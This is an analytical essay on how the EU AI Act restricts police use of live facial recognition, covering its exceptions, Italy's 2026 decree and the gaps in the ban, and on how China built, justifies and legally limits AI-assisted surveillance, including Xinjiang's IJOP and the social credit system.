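The crime must fall into one of 16 categories listed in an annex to the Act, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery, environmental crime and sabotage. It must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. A government may allow only some of these purposes or set stricter rules. It must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them.

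Even for these purposes, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". They don't always need to know the person's name. If they learn that a terrorist group plans to attack a certain place at a certain time, they can scan for all the group's known members without knowing which of them will carry out the attack. After an attack on a Christmas market, they could scan the market, the nearest railway station and the stations where departing trains will stop.

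The European Commission gives the example of a city festival where police scan everyone at the entrances, much as British police do. They check faces against a watchlist of people with outstanding arrest warrants for drug trafficking and sexual offences. Drug trafficking and some sexual offences are on the law's list of serious crimes, but the Commission still considers the operation illegal because the police are scanning in the hope that some wanted person turns up. It might be legal if they had a photograph of one wanted trafficker and reason to think he would attend.

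This reading makes the exceptions much narrower than they look, but it is also the point a government is most likely to dispute. Article 5 does not limit the length of a watchlist, so a police force could argue that it is specifically targeting each of 500 named fugitives, and the guidelines would not bind a judge.

Before using a system, police must assess its likely effect on fundamental rights and register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. They then need approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. The judge or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the scan is necessary and proportionate, and that it is limited to the time, area and people strictly necessary. The area should not normally be a whole city. Police must also report each use to two national regulators, and they may not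 make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on an alert.

In an emergency, police can start scanning without approval or registration, as long as they ask for approval within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. The Act sets no deadline for the judge's answer, so a short operation could be over before the ruling, and deleting the results would not undo an arrest or remove what officers remember.

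### What lies outside the ban

The ban's largest gap in everyday policing is retrospective identification, or identifying people from recordings, which Article 5 doesn't prohibit. Instead, Article 26 of the Act, as passed in 2024, requires police to get approval beforehand or within 48 hours when they search recordings for a suspect or convicted person. They need no approval to make a first identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a real threat of crime or a particular missing person.

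These safeguards are part of the high-risk rules, so the 2026 amendment appears to have postponed them until December 2027. Until then, police still have to follow national law and the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. This limits what police can do, but gives each force more discretion than a rule requiring a judge's approval would.

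The exemption for national security is a bigger gap for anyone worried about entrenchment. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including those used by private contractors working for an intelligence agency. An agency could scan a city's streets live to gather intelligence without breaking Article 5. The Commission stresses that the exemption depends on the purpose of the scanning, not on which organisation does it. If police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

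The Court of Justice has ruled that national security covers protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism, but not road safety or the running of the courts. It has also held that a government can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. But a government that wanted to monitor its opponents would probably describe them as a threat to the state, and secrecy would then make it hard to gather the evidence needed to challenge that description in court.

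The Act also leaves European companies largely free to sell banned systems abroad. Its definitions, in Osborne Clarke's copy, limit "placing on the market" to the EU market and "putting into service" to first use in the EU. A Paris company that built social scoring software and supplied it only to a government outside Europe would not break the ban on supplying it. The Act could still apply if the company ran the software itself from Paris, because the Act covers users based in the EU, or if anyone used the results in the EU. The ban on live identification covers only use, so even selling such a system to a European police force is legal. Separate export control laws may restrict some sales abroad.

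### A demonstration, live and a day later

Suppose police film 5,000 people marching through a city centre and compare each face with a watchlist as they pass. This meets all five conditions, so the scan is illegal unless one of the exceptions applies. General concern about disorder does not qualify as an exception. The European Commission rules out live facial recognition in the street for general security, crime prevention or overcrowding, even with body-worn cameras.

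If police had good reason to believe that a man wanted for armed robbery would be on the march, a judge might allow them to scan the route that afternoon for his face alone. The software would still have to process the faces of the other 4,999 marchers. Sabotage is also among the listed crimes, and national law largely defines it. In a country where damaging a pipeline counts as sabotage and carries a possible four-year sentence, police could seek approval to scan a climate march for an activist suspected of it.

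Suppose the police record the march and search the footage an hour later. If the people in the recording are still marching, the search probably counts as real time. By the next day they have all gone home, and the ban no longer applies.

Whether the police may search the recording the next day depends on their reason. If someone threw a bottle at an officer, the police could compare that person's face from the recording with their database, and Article 26 would not require a judge's approval for this first identification. If they wanted a list of everyone who attended, Article 26 would forbid the search, because most of those people have no link to any crime. But if these safeguards have been postponed until December 2027, the marchers would have to rely on data protection law until then.

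The EU treats live scanning more strictly partly because officers can act on it at once, but a list of names compiled the next morning could discourage people from marching just as much. Article 5 would therefore protect political opposition better if it banned identifying peaceful protesters at any time, rather than setting limits based on how quickly the police identify them.

### Italy's decree

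In 2026 the Italian government drafted a decree to bring national law into line with the AI Act. The draft included rules on police use of facial recognition in public places. *Riconoscimento facciale, come cambiano i controlli di polizia* (Posci, 2026) reported on 30 July that the draft would expand this use. Italy's data protection authority wanted more safeguards for biometric data, according to a news aggregator item, *AI Act via libera al decreto su riconoscimento facciale* (Zazoom, 2026).

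The same day, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU did not want AI to monitor where people go every day in public spaces, and called this "a clear ban". Government sources replied that Italy would continue to respect EU law. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had postponed its vote on the draft. The Commission cannot veto a national decree, though it can take a country to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. Some coverage, including Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026), nevertheless presented the warning as a veto.

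The spokesperson was right about routine monitoring of the public, but "a clear ban" leaves out the exceptions in Article 5. Countries may allow live identification for the three listed purposes if they pass a law first. Italy was entitled to have such a law, and the legal question was whether its decree stayed within the exceptions.

The cabinet approved the decree on 4 August, with some changes, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) listed the new safeguards: checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archive, and deletion of images after seven days. The approval followed a dispute between two coalition parties, Brothers of Italy and Forza Italia. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto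 il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) described the facial recognition scheme as basically unchanged, except for a stronger role for the data protection authority and tighter limits on the police.

The judge's role is probably the most important of these safeguards. In a 2021 case about Estonian phone records, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve access to them. A decree that relied on prosecutors alone might have failed for a similar reason. The seven-day rule could matter more for retrospective searches than for live ones. If it allows police to keep images of everyone who passes, they would have a week to search a recording of a demonstration. The effect on protesters would be much smaller if the rule covers only images of people who matched the watchlist.

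On 1 October, two months after the Commission's warning, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy had begun using live facial recognition. The dispute had led to more safeguards but had not prevented the deployment. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which advises governments and EU institutions but cannot stop a deployment, was monitoring the privacy and surveillance concerns as live systems spread in Europe.

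The public will struggle to tell whether Italian police stay within the exceptions. National regulators must report to the Commission each year, including how many requests judges approved or refused, and the Commission must publish yearly totals. Neither the reports nor the totals may reveal sensitive details of police operations. A very high approval rate would be a warning sign, but it could also mean that police asked only when they had a strong case.

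### Too many exceptions, or too few?

People who want a complete ban, as the EFF does, can argue that the law's exceptions are broad enough to defeat its purpose. The sixteen categories of crime cover much of serious policing, and the four-year test depends on the maximum sentence, not the one a suspect is likely to receive. A foreseeable terrorist threat may exist somewhere in a large country for years. Above all, a city that wants to find a kidnapped child within minutes needs cameras and software in place beforehand. Once it has them, only the law and the people who apply it prevent the city from using them every day.

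Each use still needs a particular target, a limited area, an end date and a judge's approval. The Commission's examples of prohibited uses include searching for shoplifters, scanning festival crowds for anyone wanted on a warrant and watching streets for general security. If police and judges follow that reading, police will use live identification occasionally rather than run a permanent network that names everyone who passes. Police also cannot use the exceptions in a country that has not passed a law allowing them.

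This is a good reply to the claim that Article 5 permits routine live scanning, but a much weaker one to the concern about entrenchment. A later government that had taken control of its courts could get approval for almost any scan, and the 24-hour rule would let it start before asking. EU membership would add an outside check, since the Commission could sue and the Court of Justice could impose fines, but such cases often take years. Countries with no live scanning system have a protection that doesn't depend on their judges, because a new government would first have to build the system.

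Police can make the opposite complaint, that the ban is too restrictive. The list of crimes excludes burglary, fraud and most sexual offences against adults, though it includes rape and trafficking. Officers can't scan a busy station for everyone wanted on a warrant, even though some of those people may be dangerous and the software could search for all of them as easily as for one. Police need specific information about where a suspect will be, and with that, they could often send officers to look for him instead.

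Defenders of the ban can answer that police keep most of their other tools. They can still search recordings after any kind of crime, check an arrested person's identity, and begin a live scan at once when someone's life is in danger. They lose the chance to catch people they were not specifically looking for at that place. Those arrests can be valuable, and the ban does let some offenders walk past cameras unrecognised. But police can make such arrests only by scanning large numbers of people they have no reason to suspect, which is what the EU set out to prevent. Adding more crimes to the list would let police seek approval to find a known burglar at a known place without giving up that principle, but letting them scan for everyone wanted on a warrant would abandon it.

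## How does the Chinese government build and justify its surveillance?

The Chinese government has spent more than twenty years building surveillance cameras and databases, and many Chinese police forces have sought systems that use them to scan crowds for anyone on a watchlist. The European Commission interprets EU law as prohibiting police from scanning crowds this way. Chinese officials defend their surveillance systems as ordinary public-security infrastructure, but they define security to include the Communist Party's hold on power.

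### From Safe Cities to Sharp Eyes

The Chinese state watched people closely long before it had cameras. In the first decades after 1949, workers depended on a work unit, an employer that also provided housing and kept a file on each worker, based partly on reports from neighbours and colleagues. This system weakened after the late 1970s, when economic reform let people move more freely. Cameras have restored some of the government's lost ability to monitor people.

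China's local governments installed surveillance systems in a series of national campaigns: Safe Cities from 2003, Skynet from 2005, Smart Cities from 2012 and Sharp Eyes from 2015. Skynet's name comes from an old saying that heaven's net has wide meshes but lets nothing through. The fullest record of how these systems were built comes from ChinaFile, an online magazine that in 2020 analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents dating back to 2004. The documents are good evidence of what officials wanted and often of what they paid for, but much weaker evidence of whether the systems work.

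Sharp Eyes grew out of a policy that nine party and government bodies issued in 2015. They wanted video cameras to cover 100% of "key public spaces" by the end of 2020, and all the cameras in those places to be connected. These targets applied only to places a local government considered important, so it could meet them without filming every street. In rural areas, the project also used cameras, televisions and smartphones in people's homes, according to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by the human rights group HRIC.

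Purchases of surveillance equipment peaked in 2018 and 2019. At least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought some in 2019 alone, and contracts mentioning Sharp Eyes totaled more than 14 billion renminbi ($2.1 billion) between 2016 and 2020. Most of the cameras were ordinary. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists.

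Officials put expensive facial recognition cameras where they would get the clearest pictures. In Xiqiao, a southern town of about 300,000 people, they planned 300 of these cameras on top of a network of more than 1,100 others. They ranked public places by how easily a camera could film faces there. Security checkpoints came first because people queue at them and pass one at a time, while pavements and scenic areas came last. Tourists climbing the local mountain would still pass ten cameras able to capture their faces.

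Human workers remain part of the system. Under "grid management", local governments divide neighbourhoods into small units and pay workers to report on the residents of each one. A former mayor of Guangzhou estimated that a worker responsible for 200 families could learn the basic facts about all of them in about three months. Researchers at the China Media Project found from patent filings that developers now want to feed these workers' reports into AI models. So far, Chinese local governments are mostly adding AI to a very large network of human helpers, though Amodei fears that AI will free governments from needing such helpers.

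### Joining the databases

By 2020 China had a huge number of cameras but no single surveillance system. ChinaFile counted more than 8,500 separate government and party buyers in about 22,000 surveillance contracts. No database held all of the country's surveillance data, and police could lose track of a person who crossed a county line.

Through the Golden Shield project, Chinese police had been trying for years to link surveillance equipment across the country with the personal information in public records (Schwarck, 2017, *Behind the Golden Shield*). By 2019 the authorities were also adding data from phone scanners (Mozur and Krolik, 2019, *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers*). A scanner beside a camera picks up identifying codes from passing phones. If the same phone and face keep passing sensors together, software can infer that they belong to one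 person.

A 2018 police handbook from Tsinghua University describes how to combine records about individuals. Its method, summarised in *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), gives each person a single code calculated from several identifiers, so that a search is quick even for someone without a national identity number. The handbook includes screenshots from a system in Hunan province. An officer there needed a login and internal permission, but no court order, to look up someone's hotel stays, train and air journeys, phone calls, social media and bank records. The overview screen counted "ethnic minorities" in the area alongside former convicts and drug addicts.

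Some police forces also wanted predictions. In 2017 a district police bureau in the north-eastern city of Harbin asked for software that would chart a person's daily travel, trace their payments and link people who had stayed at the same hotel or taken the same plane. The software would also learn from past terrorism cases to make predictions about "all people". ChinaFile found the request in a tender, so it is unclear whether the bureau ever got a system that could do this.

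China's surveillance databases are still not fully connected. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping centralised political control over internal security without unifying the agencies that carry it out, and that the government is using AI to work around these divisions. The divisions give people some protection from surveillance, but it is unreliable. NetAskari, for example, recalls that police in sensitive regions were sometimes waiting at the station when reporters arrived.

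### The 2026 upgrades

Facial recognition spread through China from the mid-2010s, but it mainly helped police find particular people. In 2024, after a string of violent attacks, Public Security Minister Wang Xiaohong issued a directive that led to a new round of upgrades. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* reports that the Financial Times examined more than a dozen procurement documents from this round.

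The upgrades let police look for types of people and behavior as well as specific individuals. Officers using the latest equipment from Hikvision, a large Chinese camera maker, can type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and the software finds matching footage. They don't need a photograph of the person, as they would for a watchlist search. New cameras can also send alerts about erratic driving, a gathering crowd, trespassing or someone who seems about to jump from a bridge. In the northern city of Datong, a police tender listed cameras that identify people's gender, posture and clothing.

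Some agencies are keeping their old cameras and replacing only the computers that process the video, which is much cheaper. Chinese authorities may also find it easier than American ones to connect privately owned cameras, since several provinces have already sought platforms that send video from hotels, shops, schools and petrol stations to the police. But a dozen documents are too few to show how far the upgrades have spread, and the early upgrades are concentrated in dense urban areas and around military and government buildings.

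Developers also promise to predict trouble. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the use of language models to strengthen surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The Fujian Police Academy has proposed software that combines data from cameras and sound sensors with official reports to detect a protest as it forms. A university in Chongqing designed a system to score petitioners, people who ask higher officials to correct an injustice. It would rate people as high risk if they posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had no steady job for a year, or stayed indoors for a week.

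These designs may never come into use, and people selling such products have reason to exaggerate. Zhang (2026) reported in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* on a Beijing trade fair where companies said their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A camera may be able to estimate a pulse, but a racing pulse doesn't show why someone is nervous. *China's security state sells an AI dream* describes a 2025 police technology conference where Wang found it hard to tell which products worked. But some customers had already paid, including the city of Dongguan, which had signed a $2 million contract for profiles of mobile phone users based on their movements, deliveries and contacts.

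### What one person's profile contains

In January 2026 Marc Hofer, a former foreign correspondent in China who publishes as NetAskari, opened an unsecured website and found his own photograph and passport number. The site was designed for police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, to monitor foreigners. It held close to 12,000 entries, including more than 700 on foreigners living in the city, according to NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

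Profiles could combine several kinds of record:

- **Identity:** passport number, photograph, mobile number, address, occupation, marital status and sometimes religion.
- **Movements:** flights, hotel stays, sightings by street cameras, and train journeys down to the carriage and seat.
- **Daily life:** hospital visits, petrol purchases, regular shops, and photographs from the face-scanning gates at a ski resort.
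- **Relationships:** a graph of who met whom, and how often.
- **Police labels:** a risk level, and tags such as "trackable" or "key person", a term for people the authorities consider a threat to order.

Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for The Telegraph, found that her surveillance file recorded 78 sightings of her at a single junction. It also listed when she had entered and left supermarkets and subway stations, and included a graph for identifying her associates. Police could use these records to work out which of her contacts might be sources.

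*New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a system that alerts police the moment a tagged journalist enters their area. The version Hofer saw was a test system with no live data, so it could not send such alerts. Every person had the same risk level, 63%, which NetAskari, in *Sharp Eyes*, took to be a placeholder. Parts of the site were unfinished, its username and password were already filled in, and it had disappeared by May. A log showed recent logins from several police stations, but it isn't known whether police ever used the system in their work.

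But the data came from real records. The site contained details of more than 300 foreign reporters, several of whom had never been to Zhangjiakou, and their photographs appeared to come from visa applications in Beijing. Whoever built it had obtained police files and a private ski resort's visitor records. Hofer thinks the profile is a standard template that police also use for Chinese citizens. The platform itself doesn't prove this, but he is probably at least partly right, since the Hunan system already combined many of the same records.

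### The official case

The government presents its use of AI in policing as part of the Peaceful China Initiative, also translated as "Safe China". *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety and reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025, though the figure alone can't show what caused the fall. Few people would object to most of the article's examples, such as robotic dogs for bomb disposal and software that detects fraud. But it also reports that police investigated more than 170 cases of AI-generated online rumours in the first half of 2026, and governments can easily apply the word "rumour" to criticism.

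The initiative is based on the comprehensive national security concept, which Xi introduced in 2014 and which covers nearly every area of government. The State Council Information Office's *Abstract of white paper on China's national security in new era* (2026), which summarizes a 2025 white paper, describes the people's security as the concept's ultimate goal. Officials also call political security fundamental and define its core as the safety of the party's rule and the socialist system. The Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* counts more than 70 uses of the Chinese character for stability in the white paper and attributes them to a fear of turmoil.

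This doctrine helps explain why the government treats terrorism, violent attacks and unrest as one problem. Officials worry that aggrieved people whom nobody is watching could start any of them. In the 2015 policy that led to Sharp Eyes, they argued that easier travel and communication let people from different places "band together", which made it harder to predict both "vicious crimes and mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots. Local officials also have a personal reason to treat protests like crimes, because a large protest can damage their careers as badly as a serious crime.

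Recent attacks have made the argument more persuasive. In November 2024 a man drove into a crowd in the southern city of Zhuhai and killed 35 people. Police said he was angry about his divorce settlement. He was not part of any terrorist group that police could have infiltrated. If private anger can lead to mass murder, officials have a reason to look for warning signs among people with no link to extremism. Local lists of "key persons" already include former prisoners, drug users, people with serious mental illness and petitioners.

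A Chinese official could defend the whole system by pointing out that hundreds of millions of people live away from their home towns, where neighbours and employers might once have noticed that something was wrong. In 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, and a bombing at a market in Urumqi killed 39 more that spring. The official could argue that safety is a condition of every other right, because the dead have no freedom of speech and people who are afraid to take a train have lost some of their freedom too. On this view, a century of invasion, civil war and political chaos has given Chinese people good reason to fear disorder more than cameras. The official could add that police in London and New York use similar tools, and that foreign governments with different histories have no business deciding how China should balance safety against privacy.

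Hong Kong's police made a shorter version of this case in November 2026, when they switched on facial recognition across the city's SmartView camera network. According to *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), the police said the system would help solve crimes, find lost children and safeguard national security. They also promised that officers would check every result and that the force would keep personal data for six months at most.

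The official case for surveillance is strong when it concerns violence. People need safety before they can make much use of other rights, and a government that ignored attacks like the one in Zhuhai would be failing them. But this argument justifies looking for people who may be violent, and it doesn't explain why police should score petitioners or watch for protest banners. The appeal to history can also be used against the official case, because Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, the worst disorder in the People's Republic, from the top of the party, and citizens had no means of stopping him.

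The concept of political security fills the gap in the argument by treating peaceful opposition to the party as a danger in itself. In the catastrophic-risk framing, entrenchment is the harm, whereas Chinese officials openly treat protecting the party's rule as one of the purposes of security work. The two sides may largely agree about what surveillance is for but disagree about whether a party should be able to make itself so hard to remove.

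### What Chinese people think

Officials can point to surveys in which many Chinese people accept facial recognition. In 2019 the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Centre in Beijing ran an online survey of about 6,000 people. Roughly two-thirds agreed that the technology had made places such as public transport, campuses and shopping areas safer. But 80% worried about poor data security, and 57% that someone could track their movements.

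Chinese respondents were also more accepting of facial recognition than Western ones in a 2019 online survey of more than 6,000 people (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, *Between security and convenience*, 2021). About two-thirds of those in China accepted it in general, compared with around half in Britain and the United States and under 40% in Germany.

Neither survey is representative of the whole country. People chose to take part in the Nandu survey, and online samples tend to miss older and rural residents. People who say a technology improves safety may also not approve of how police use it. ChinaFile found that many people didn't realise how much the authorities could see, so some may have approved of a simpler system than the one the police were building.

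Fear makes the answers even harder to interpret, because people who think the government may be watching have a reason to praise it. Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They give one group a list of harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one. No one has to reveal their own opinion of it.

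*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) used this method. More than 90% of respondents supported the party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in the list experiments. Subtracting the same amount from the facial recognition results would be wrong, because complaining about leaked data is much safer than criticising the party, and the Nandu respondents evidently felt able to do it. Support for cameras may well be real, especially among people who have never had trouble with the police, but surveys probably overstate support for the cameras' political uses.

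### Xinjiang

The most serious evidence against the government's justification comes from Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. After the attacks of 2013 and 2014, the authorities there built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that collected data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' home visits, and listed people for police to investigate. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch analysed a police app connected to the system and found that the grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and seldom talking to neighbours.

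According to a leaked official bulletin, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017, roughly one resident in 400. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" centres and placed 706 in criminal detention. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated. If the figures are right, officials locked up about two-thirds of the people on the list within days. They could hardly have investigated each case properly so quickly, so human review offered little protection against software that treated ordinary behaviour as suspicious.

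In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang and that its detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. The office relied on official documents, satellite images, other records and interviews with 40 people. The link between surveillance and persecution is unusually direct in Xinjiang, because the surveillance platform there helped officials choose whom to detain.

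The Chinese government rejected the assessment in a reply of more than 100 pages. It said the UN office had relied on lies from anti-China forces and presumed China's guilt. It described the centres as schools for people influenced by extremism and said that all trainees had graduated. It also pointed out that Xinjiang had gone more than five years without a terrorist attack. On surveillance, officials have said that many countries use modern technology to keep order and that Xinjiang's cameras do not target any ethnic group.

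Government purchasing documents contradict this last claim. A 2017 study for Shawan, a county in northern Xinjiang, recommended 4,791 networked cameras, 70 of them with facial recognition. Fifty of those 70 were meant for mosques, although nearly two-thirds of the county's residents were Han Chinese, the country's majority group. Outside Xinjiang, authorities in Guangxi and Beijing asked for software that could tell whether a person was Uyghur. Local governments may not have installed everything described in these documents, but the documents leave little doubt that they wanted to monitor Muslims, and Uyghurs in particular.

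The absence of attacks is a better argument. Security measures on this scale may well have prevented some, and Kunming and Urumqi showed how deadly such attacks could be. But the government introduced mass detention, checkpoints, extra police stations and the IJOP at around the same time, so nobody can tell which of them made the difference. The absence of attacks also doesn't show that the government needed to detain thousands of people in a week, most of whom could not have been planning violence.

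Much of the surveillance technology in Xinjiang was the same as elsewhere in China. In most provinces the authorities looked for particular "key persons", but in Xinjiang they treated whole ethnic and religious groups as suspects and put police at checkpoints throughout the region to act on the results. Other provinces would need far more officers to copy this but relatively little new software, since police can add an ethnic group to their searches without replacing the cameras.

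Similar methods have appeared in neighbouring Qinghai, where almost half the population is not Han. Police there collected iris scans on a large scale from 2019 to 2022, and Citizen Lab's *Mass Surveillance* says the police treated entire communities as potential threats. A national law on ethnic unity that took effect in 2026 could expand surveillance further, because it forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. The authorities would have to monitor what families say and write to one another, and street cameras would be of little use for that.

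## Does Chinese law limit surveillance, and is social credit the scoring that Europe bans?

Chinese law restricts in some detail what companies may do with people's faces. It also places several duties on the police but mostly leaves them to enforce those duties on themselves. The EU's ban on social scoring would not cover most of the social credit system, although many people in Europe think of that system as the ban's main target. The ban would probably cover a police risk score that was designed at a Chinese university and is not part of social credit.

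### Limits on cameras

China's main privacy statute is the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, and they must have prominent signs. Operators may use the images only for public security unless each person separately consents to another use. For example, a shopping centre that installed facial recognition cameras to prevent theft could not also use them to recognise its best customers without those customers' consent.

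This rule restricts the police much less, because public security is already their purpose. Chinese officials also treat protests as a threat to public order, so it would be hard to argue in China that identifying protesters falls outside the purpose Article 26 allows.

The law applies to state bodies. Under Article 34 they must stay within their legal powers and procedures, and process no more data than their duties require. They must also inform people, unless the law requires secrecy or the notice would hinder official work. But they don't need consent when a statutory duty makes the processing necessary, an exemption that Article 13 gives to anyone who processes personal data.

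The police platform in Zhangjiakou, which held photographs from a ski resort's face-scanning gates, shows how the rules differ for commercial and police use. The resort would need each guest's separate consent to sell the photographs to an advertiser, but not to give them to the police if it had a legal duty to do so. The police would not have to tell the guests if telling them would interfere with police work, and the guests would then also lose their right to see the records.

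A more specific regulation on public-security cameras took effect in April 2025. The legal scholar Larry Backer reproduces it in full, with a translation, in *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025). The regulation bans cameras inside hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets and changing rooms. Organisations that run cameras in busy public places must register them with the police and log who looks at the footage and why. State bodies may retrieve footage only under powers and procedures set by law, and only as far as their duties require. The regulation itself does not require them to get approval from a judge or anyone outside the government.

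Some of China's rules help investigators more than the people on camera. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days, and after that they don't have to delete it until it has served its purpose. Italy's decree requires deletion after seven days.

A company that puts a camera in a changing room faces a fine of up to 20,000 yuan (about $2,760). Police officers who break the regulation face discipline from their superiors, or prosecution if they have committed a crime. Anyone may file a complaint against them, but China has no independent courts to check police power, as Daum points out in *Untrustworthy*, an essay on social credit. The duties on police still have some value. A log of who opened which recording could help a police chief catch an officer who sells footage, which the chief has good reason to want, but it would do little to protect a petitioner whom the chief wants to find.

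### Guo Bing and the safari park

The best-known Chinese case on facial recognition was against a company. In late 2019 Hangzhou Safari Park replaced its fingerprint gates with face-scanning ones and told customers it would turn away anyone who didn't use them. Guo Bing, an associate professor of law, refused to register and sued.

In November 2020, a district court ordered the park to delete Guo's photograph, and in April 2021 a higher court ordered it to delete his fingerprints too, according to China Justice Observer. He also won just over 1,000 yuan in compensation. State media said people could now "bravely say no to facial recognition". But the South China Morning Post noted that the court had not examined whether the park could keep refusing entry to people who declined facial recognition. That was the question Guo cared about, and in Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future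 of Facial Recognition in China*, he calls a verdict that only deletes his data "basically a waste of paper".

Four years later, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued the rule Guo wanted in its *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), in force since June 2025. Organisations may no longer make facial recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would work, and they must offer a convenient alternative to anyone who objects. The park would probably have to let Guo in some other way today. Organisations must also assess the effect on people's rights before using facial recognition, and register with the authorities once they hold facial data on 100,000 people.

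The measures do not exempt the police by name, but several of the rules, including the one that face data must stay on the device that collected it, do not apply where other laws or regulations provide otherwise. Wang Xiaohong, the minister whose 2024 directive led to the latest camera upgrades, co-signed the measures, and his police help supervise compliance. The measures also do not cover research or training algorithms, which benefits companies that develop police software, though the privacy law still applies to them.

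A 2023 draft of China's facial recognition rules prohibited using the technology to analyse a person's ethnicity or religion, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Firms using facial recognition in China face new rules with some exceptions* (2023). The final text has no such clause. The draft made exceptions for national and public security, so it might not have stopped police from buying software that picks out Uyghurs, but they would have had to rely on an exception. It would also have stopped hotels and landlords from using such software without people's consent.

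### What social credit consists of

Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, report that China has no universal social credit scoring scheme at the national level. Many people believe that the Chinese government gives every citizen a single score that rises and falls with their behaviour, an idea that Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls "more bogeyman than reality". Research papers still repeat parts of it. Sania and colleagues (2026), for instance, cite the social credit system as an example of AI mass surveillance that classifies data for "behavioral scoring".

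Many foreign readers seem to have made this mistake by combining the government's ambition with a private company's score. In its 2014 plan for the system, the government promised to make it hard for discredited people "to take a single step". A year later, the company Ant Financial developed Sesame Credit, which turned customers' shopping habits into a three-digit number. One of its executives suggested that buying beer might make a person look less trustworthy, according to The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*.

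The government's own system has three main parts that matter here, and the court blacklist has the harshest effects on individuals. Since 2013 Chinese courts have listed people who defy a judgment, typically by refusing to pay a debt they could afford. People on the list may not buy plane tickets or seats on the fastest trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. Blocking a ticket sale takes no AI, because the booking system only has to check the buyer's identity number against the list.

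The newest national plan, which the State Council issued in March 2026, covers companies. Backer reproduces it in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). Government departments will grade companies from A to D at least once a year, mainly on whether they obey laws and regulations. Regulators will adjust their supervision to the grade, and banks may consider it when they lend. Companies can appeal, and under separate rules that took effect in April 2026 they can apply to have bad records removed, as the law firm CMS explains in *Corporate Reputation in China*. The plan bars officials from using the grades to cut public services that a company is legally entitled to, and requires ministries to clear up unauthorised local ratings of companies by the end of 2026.

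Local scores for individuals come closest to the popular image of social credit, but most cities don't have one. Chen and Grossklags found 56 such schemes launched between 2017 and 2022, of which 55 belonged to cities and one to the province of Hainan. About 8% of China's nearly 700 cities therefore had a scheme. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, counts only 19. The counts probably differ because Stanford's covers only about 330 cities and leaves out schemes that don't combine rewards with punishments.

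It is hard to say how much of this uses AI. Some cities claim to run complex models that update people's scores in real time, while others add and subtract points. These claims are weak evidence, because officials benefit from looking advanced. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the Berlin institute MERICS, described social credit as the "least digitised" of China's high-tech monitoring systems. That judgement is five years old, but the blacklist and the company grades still need little more than shared databases.

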